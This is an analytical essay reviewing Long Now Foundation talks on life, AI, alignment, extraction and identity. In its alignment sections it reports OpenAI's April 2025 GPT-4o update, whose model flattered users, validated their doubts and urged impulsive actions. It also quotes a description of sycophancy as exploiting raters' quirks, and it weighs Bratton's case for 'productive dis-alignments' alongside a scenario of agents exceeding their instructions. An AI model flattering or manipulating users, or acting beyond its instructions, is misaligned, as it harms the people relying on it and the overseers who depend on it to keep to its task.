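They disagree about what makes the result alive. Agüera y Arcas thinks it is function, and that because living systems carry out functions that are computable in Turing's sense, other materials could carry them out too. Walker calls computation "fundamentally the wrong paradigm for understanding life" in her essay for the Long Now Foundation, "Why the Physics Underlying Life is Fundamental and Computation is Not". She sees life as a physical process in which the past determines what can exist next, and thinks a theory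 of life must start from quantities anyone can measure.

One of her reasons is the number of possibilities. Chemists estimate that just four elements can form 10<sup>60</sup> molecules of up to 30 atoms, too many for any computer to list or for the universe to make. She concludes that reality cannot be computational. But a computation doesn't have to list every possibility. There are about 10<sup>154</sup> possible 64-byte programs, and the soup produces a self-copier after testing about 5 million of them.

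Walker also argues that life produces futures that nobody can compute, even in principle, and compares this to the halting problem. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The comparison counts against her argument, because Turing's proof is about computers and shows that a computation can be unpredictable. Agüera y Arcas discusses the same proof in his essay and doesn't see it as a threat to his view. Walker makes a separate, more radical claim that future possibilities don't exist until the universe constructs them, but the halting problem doesn't support it.

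Walker's argument about measurement is better. The computational complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can find that length, and it varies with the programming language. Walker wants a law of physics, which should not depend on who is describing the object. She makes a similar point about function, which people can identify only in relation to what already exists. Agüera y Arcas also says that function consists of relationships, but he treats it as fundamental, and this is their main disagreement. He wants to know what a system can do, while she wants to know what had to happen for it to exist, and a theory could answer one question well and leave the other open.

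### What follows for AI

Agüera y Arcas considers AI part of life in a broad sense. He would count everything functional as life, including technology. He also thinks a language model can be intelligent, whatever it is made of.

Walker's theory leads to a more limited conclusion, that AI could be part of a living lineage without being an organism. She treats the lineage, not the individual organism, as the basic unit of life. Complex objects, including technologies, come only from "informational lineages", according to *Recursive Worlds* (2025), Synthetic Zero's summary of another of her essays. A language model, like a bird's nest, is therefore strong evidence of life somewhere, but that doesn't make the model alive. Her view also casts doubt on the soup as a second origin of life, because the programs ran on a computer that only a long line of living things could have produced.

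Neither view settles whether AI is conscious. Agüera y Arcas writes that "in this account" modern models are conscious, because he defines consciousness by the ability to model other minds and oneself, which a helpful assistant needs. This conclusion depends mostly on his definition and very little on evolution. On stage he was more careful, and said he did not think consciousness was the same for a language model as for a person. The philosophers David Chalmers and Susan Schneider have imagined a machine that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing. He replies that nobody believes in "fruit zombies", which pick fruit without recognizing it. But picking fruit is good evidence of recognition because recognition is an ability, and the dispute is over whether experience is only an ability. Walker thinks current science lacks the framework to understand consciousness at all.

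We can infer even less about AI's safety from its origin in life. Agüera y Arcas offers the reassurance that older forms of life persist, citing bacteria, which found more places to live after complex cells evolved. But a kind of organism can flourish while many of its members die out, and mitochondria survived by giving up their independence, which few people would want for humanity. He acknowledged that the history of life includes collapses, die-offs and "aggressive symbioses", and he notes in his essay that new ways of cooperating also allow new forms of manipulation and parasitism. In the soup he showed on stage, for example, one program had filled about 5,000 of 8,192 places by overwriting what was in them.

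At the end of the evening, he warned against confusing how things are with how they should be, and recalled the harm people had done by drawing policies from Darwin. Bratton then suggested a society based on "social symbiogenesis" instead of social Darwinism, and Agüera y Arcas agreed.

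## What did the speakers say about alignment, power and identity?

A society based on "social symbiogenesis" would need people and machines to adjust to each other. Bratton had already argued for this in January 2025, saying that people who think about alignment usually expect only the machines to adjust.

### Bratton's case against alignment

Bratton asked what exactly AI is supposed to align with. In the Long Now Foundation's transcript, he says that much of the debate presumes a "relatively naive image" of human needs, desires and values, and that everything will work out if AI simply amplifies them. He asked whether people who had met humans were sure they wanted that. He had already raised the issue in a London lecture in June 2023. Antikythera's notice for the lecture, *After Alignment* (2023), asks whether aligning machines to "human wishes and self-image" is a useful tactic for design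 or "a dubious metaphysics".

Bratton accepted that AI should do what a person asks of it and should not help anyone make chemical weapons. He objected to using human culture and behaviour as the "North Star" for AI's development. He saw the same habit in how people treat Alan Turing's test. Turing proposed that if a computer can pass for a person in conversation, we should grant that something is going on inside it. Bratton said people now tend to reverse this and disqualify any machine that doesn't think the way humans believe they think.

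One of his reasons is that he sees AI as an existential technology, like the telescope, and what people discover with it may change what they value. He concludes that alignment must be "bidirectional", with people also adjusting to what AI reveals. But the telescope is an awkward example for him, because it could overturn astronomers' beliefs by doing exactly what they wanted, which was to show them what is there. An AI could also surprise its users this much without having different aims from theirs.

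His other reason is the risk of what he calls "alignment overfitting". In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Bratton uses the word for AI that does exactly what people want in every case, and he said the pinnacle of human-centred design is arguably the slot machine. He thinks most people consider only two possibilities: less alignment with bad results, and more alignment with good ones. He wants to explore less alignment with good results, and to cultivate and protect "productive dis-alignments".

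A slot machine is a better example of a machine aligned with its owner than of human-centred design, though. Players want to win, but the machine keeps them playing while they lose, which is what the casino wants.

Alignment researchers also have a reply, since they already distinguish between an AI that obeys instructions, one that satisfies people's wants, and one that serves the values people hold after thinking them over. If a gambler asks for one more game, an obedient AI starts it, one built to satisfy wants makes it as exciting as possible, and one that serves the gambler's considered values might remind the gambler that rent is due. Bratton's slot machine is a good argument against stopping at obedience or satisfaction, but not against alignment with considered values. That is hard for a different reason, which is that people disagree about their values and change them.

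### A test of over-alignment

OpenAI provided a real case three months after the lecture, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model try too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

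This is close to what Bratton had feared. A company adjusted a system to give people what they liked in the moment, and the result was bad for them. However, alignment researchers would call this misalignment. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which a model may win by exploiting its raters' quirks "rather than actually improving the responses". The episode supports Bratton's warning more than his remedy. OpenAI responded by choosing what it hoped was a better target, long-term satisfaction, and did not loosen the model's connection to what people want.

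His examples of productive dis-alignment also give little support to the remedy. In one, cheap energy makes complexity cheap, then computation, then intelligence, which in turn makes energy cheaper. In another, research on animal and plant intelligence is starting to connect with research on AI. Both are unplanned effects of a technology on society, and neither involves an AI system that ignores its instructions or pursues an aim its users would reject. People can welcome such effects while still wanting AI to stay within its task.

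Staying within the task matters more in Bratton's scenario of the near future. He combined two predictions common in January 2025, that AI agents were about to spread and that AI would reach roughly human level around 2027. The world might then have 8 billion human minds and 80 billion machine minds of similar ability, and later 100 or 1,000 machine minds for every human one. He said that what counts as a society would go "back to first principles".

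If one in a million of those agents exceeded its instructions each day, there would be 80,000 incidents a day. The incidents would not be independent, because many agents would probably be copies of the same few models and share their faults. Agents that can communicate can also make mistakes together. The companies that owned those models could change the behaviour of billions of agents at once, so 80 billion agents would not be much like 80 billion citizens.

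### Crawford on empire and extraction

Crawford's lecture on 12 November 2025 was about who owns such systems and who bears their costs. According to the podcast description, she traced a line from Renaissance perspective, the geometric method of painting depth, to AI image models. She argued that shifts in the power to represent the world shape empires, economies and people's shared sense of reality.

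She also led the audience through a very large diagram she had made with the artist and researcher Vladan Joler. *Calculating Empires* (Crawford and Joler, 2023) runs time up the vertical axis from the sixteenth century and places systems ranging from algorithms to borders along the horizontal axis. Its four themes are communication, computation, classification and control. Crawford and Joler begin around 1500 because new trade routes, better navigation and the printing press were helping European empires expand at that time. Europeans went on to catalogue and privatize land, plants and animals. Crawford and Joler see echoes of these practices in today's concentrated technology and military industries.

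A diagram with so many connections shows resemblance more easily than cause. Empires used printing, for example, but so did their opponents. To show that AI concentrates power because of this history, Crawford and Joler would have to explain why similar tools sometimes spread power instead. They call the work "necessarily partial, subjective", and it is probably most useful as a source of questions about who builds a system and whom it classifies.

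Crawford spoke of a "metabolic rift", the sociologist John Bellamy Foster's name for a process Karl Marx described. On small farms, human and animal waste went back into the soil. When people moved to cities, their waste became pollution, while the fields lost nutrients and farmers had to buy fertilizer. In the lecture, Crawford cited the chemist Justus von Liebig's complaint that agriculture was "robbing" the soil. She also said that forests were devastated by demand for a latex that the physicist Michael Faraday found to be a good insulator. The latex was presumably gutta-percha, the usual covering for undersea telegraph cables, which collectors often obtained by felling the trees.

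Crawford (2025) had applied the idea to AI two months earlier in *Eating the Future*. Her closest parallel to Liebig's soil is the web. Chatbots summarize what people publish online, so readers stop visiting the original sites, and the sites lose the advertising income that paid for the writing. AI companies thereby weaken a source they depend on.

Crawford is less convincing when she forecasts that AI will "eat itself". Researchers have found that models degenerate when they train on too much of their own output, but developers can filter their training data and mix in new human work. Models have improved greatly since she wrote, so the forecast looks wrong so far.

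The physical burden of AI is real, although some of Crawford's figures are loose. She says the International Energy Agency forecast that AI will use as much electricity as Japan by 2030, but the agency's figure was for all data centres, not only those running AI. In *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a discussion of data centres with Otero Verzier in spring 2026, she said that level was only two years away. Her evidence about particular places is better. In South Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI needed more power than the grid could supply and brought in gas turbines that emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. The people living nearby are mostly Black and already had high rates of asthma, so the case shows who bears the added risk but not yet how much harm the turbines have done.

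*Kate Crawford*, an unsigned profile apparently by someone who was in the theatre, adds that Crawford described the unseen workers who label and filter data. It also reports that she wanted people to see these systems clearly rather than fear them.

Crawford's essay had already suggested some answers to Kevin Kelly's closing question about non-extractive AI: other energy systems, cooperative ownership, and "cultural protocols that resist algorithmic ingestion". In 2026 she added that a company building a data centre for $10 billion should also have to pay for the power grid, schools and hospitals. These proposals would share the benefits more fairly, but a cooperative would still need minerals, electricity and cooling water, and paying for a town's school would compensate it for extraction without ending the extraction.

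Chile offers some evidence on whether governments can impose such conditions. Marina Otero Verzier, an architect, joined the team that drafted the country's national plan for data centres, which steers companies towards a few suitable areas. The companies stayed, although some people had feared they would leave for Argentina or Mexico. The same government then raised the threshold for environmental reports so that data centres no longer had to file them, and the public lost its main source of figures on their water and energy use.

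### Allado-McDowell on being modelled

Classification, one of Crawford and Joler's four themes, also changes how people see themselves. K Allado-McDowell had given a talk on this in February 2025. The talk started from the historian Fred Turner's account of the Committee for National Morale, a group that worked against German propaganda in the Second World War. Its members, who included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, associated mass broadcasting with fascism. They hoped that exhibitions people could wander through freely would encourage them to become independent, democratic citizens.

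Allado-McDowell extended this history into a theory of four media types, in which each type takes about 30 years to become dominant and absorbs the one before it. In the Long Now Foundation's transcript, each type has a space, a kind of content and a kind of identity.

| Medium | Period of growth | Space | Content | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, such as television | 1920–1950 | Centralized | Programmes | Demographic, such as an age group |
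| Immersive, such as walk-through exhibitions | 1950–1980 | Distributed | Experiences | Constructed by each visitor |
| Network, such as social media | 1980–2010 | Circulatory | Memes | Fractal, as people move among many small groups |
| Neural, such as generative AI | 2010–2040 | High-dimensional | Generated or "hallucinated" | Embedded in a statistical model |

Allado-McDowell called this an "artificial framework", and the dates are too neat. Television remained popular long after 1950, and the theory doesn't explain why a cycle should last 30 years. The timing matters because Allado-McDowell argues that neural media are halfway through their cycle and therefore still malleable. Acting early may be wise, but nobody knows how much time is left.

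The word "embedded" comes from machine learning. In *Neural Media*, Allado-McDowell (2025) defines an embedding as a location in a mathematical space where the distance between two objects reflects how similar they are. For instance, a music service might describe each listener with several hundred numbers, so that people with similar tastes get similar numbers, and then recommend what the nearest listeners enjoyed. Television ratings, by contrast, sorted viewers into only a few crude groups, such as adults aged 18 to 49.

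An embedding shapes a person through a feedback loop. A company's system records what someone does and uses the resulting embedding to decide which posts, dates, loans or insurance prices to offer, then records how the person reacts. People also begin to describe themselves in the system's terms, as when dating app users say they are in the top 20% for height. For Allado-McDowell, freedom now means being able to construct oneself "despite, against, or alongside one's embedding".

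Lenders and insurers sorted people by statistics long before neural networks, however, and a credit score is a single number, not an embedding. Newer systems can place people more finely and also generate content to suit each person's position. Allado-McDowell gives vivid examples of this but doesn't measure how much it changes anyone.

Allado-McDowell traces "AI slop", the bland or garbled material that cheap generators produce, to the bell curve that one early type of image generator used to organize its internal codes. This explanation has a technical problem, because the curve is a mathematical convenience and doesn't place average pictures or opinions at its centre. Slop on Facebook is probably conventional because its makers want clicks from as many people as possible, as Allado-McDowell also points out.

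In the essay, Allado-McDowell thinks designers prefer to solve alignment through personalization, by giving each user an agent that acts on that user's interests. This would avoid Bratton's complaint about a single naive picture of human values. But an agent with someone's private history would know what tempts that person, so it could also be better at keeping them hooked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised "more personalization features" as part of its response to the flattering update.

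Allado-McDowell's main hope was to train AI on the non-human world. Researchers already apply machine learning to whale recordings, and others map underground fungi or model the Earth from satellite images. Such models might help people see themselves as one species among many that depend on each other. Allado-McDowell admits that the same models could lead to "total capture" of the planet. For example, a fishing company could use a map of animal migration as easily as a conservationist could.

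Allado-McDowell sees the ecological crisis as a problem of coordination, not information, but models of whales and fungi mainly supply information. They would help with coordination only if they changed people's concerns enough to change their behavior. The first photographs of the whole Earth did something like this for the environmental movement, but carbon emissions kept rising.

### Carson's mirror

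Kim Carson gave her talk on 22 April 2025, three days before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, she uses personalized AI models as creative collaborators and sees AI as a mirror that can jolt people into seeing their abilities afresh. She spoke alongside videos that the artist Charles Lindsay had made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She said that society needs more imagination, not "more optimization", and that we alone can answer some questions about ourselves.

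Unlike a mirror, which shows people what is there whether they like it or not, a chatbot composes its answer, and within a week many of its users were getting answers that told them what they wanted to hear. The risk is greater with a personalized model, which is likely to return ideas its user already favours. Carson also praised vulnerability as a condition of creativity, but a user who confides in a system gives it more information it could use to manipulate them.

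Allado-McDowell, who wrote a book with GPT-3, gave more practical advice, telling users to be clear about their own motives before they start and to notice when the system is steering them elsewhere. Allado-McDowell also said that generated material has no meaning by itself, and the artist's job is to give it a context. Carson's approach probably works well for people with her experience, who know what they are trying to make, but it is riskier for someone lonely who mainly wants approval.

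### Human-centredness or concentrated power?

The speakers disagreed most about what is wrong with AI as companies now build it. Bratton blamed human-centredness, while Crawford blamed the concentration of power and the extraction that supports it. Allado-McDowell blamed both, calling today's embeddings "highly human-centric" and "very product-centric". Carson wanted AI to be more human-centred, and the summary of her talk hardly mentions the technology's owners. Crawford would question whose reflection Carson sees, because an image generator's output draws on the unpaid work of many other people.

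Bratton complained that critics fault AI both for being too unlike humans and for merely reproducing human systems of power. He took this as a sign of confusion, but both criticisms can be true of the same system. A hiring program can copy an employer's old prejudices and also lack a decent manager's judgement.

He granted that centralization is a serious issue, but suggested that the availability of AI for a monthly subscription may be "the democratizing factor", since the public had no such access to earlier means of production. DeepSeek had just strengthened his point by giving away a capable model. But subscribers have no say in how a company trains its model or what it will charge next year. Few people could build a rival when the industry spent $450 billion on data centres in 2025 alone, by Crawford's figures.

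Otero Verzier came to doubt the idea of moving humans from the centre. She once studied data centres as "posthuman architecture", buildings designed without people in mind. She now says that humanity is already off-centre, in the sense that companies put the benefits of a few above the well-being of most people. Bratton could answer that he was talking about intelligence, not about whose welfare counts, and that a person who doesn't see human minds as the peak of evolution can still want clean air in Memphis.

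That answer is fair, but it doesn't address a problem with his proposal for two-way alignment. People would be adjusting to a company's product, which the company can change overnight, as OpenAI did twice in one week. Crawford's position is also incomplete, because changing who owns AI doesn't settle what it should do. Many governments run lotteries, for example, and public ownership hasn't made the games better for the people who play them most.
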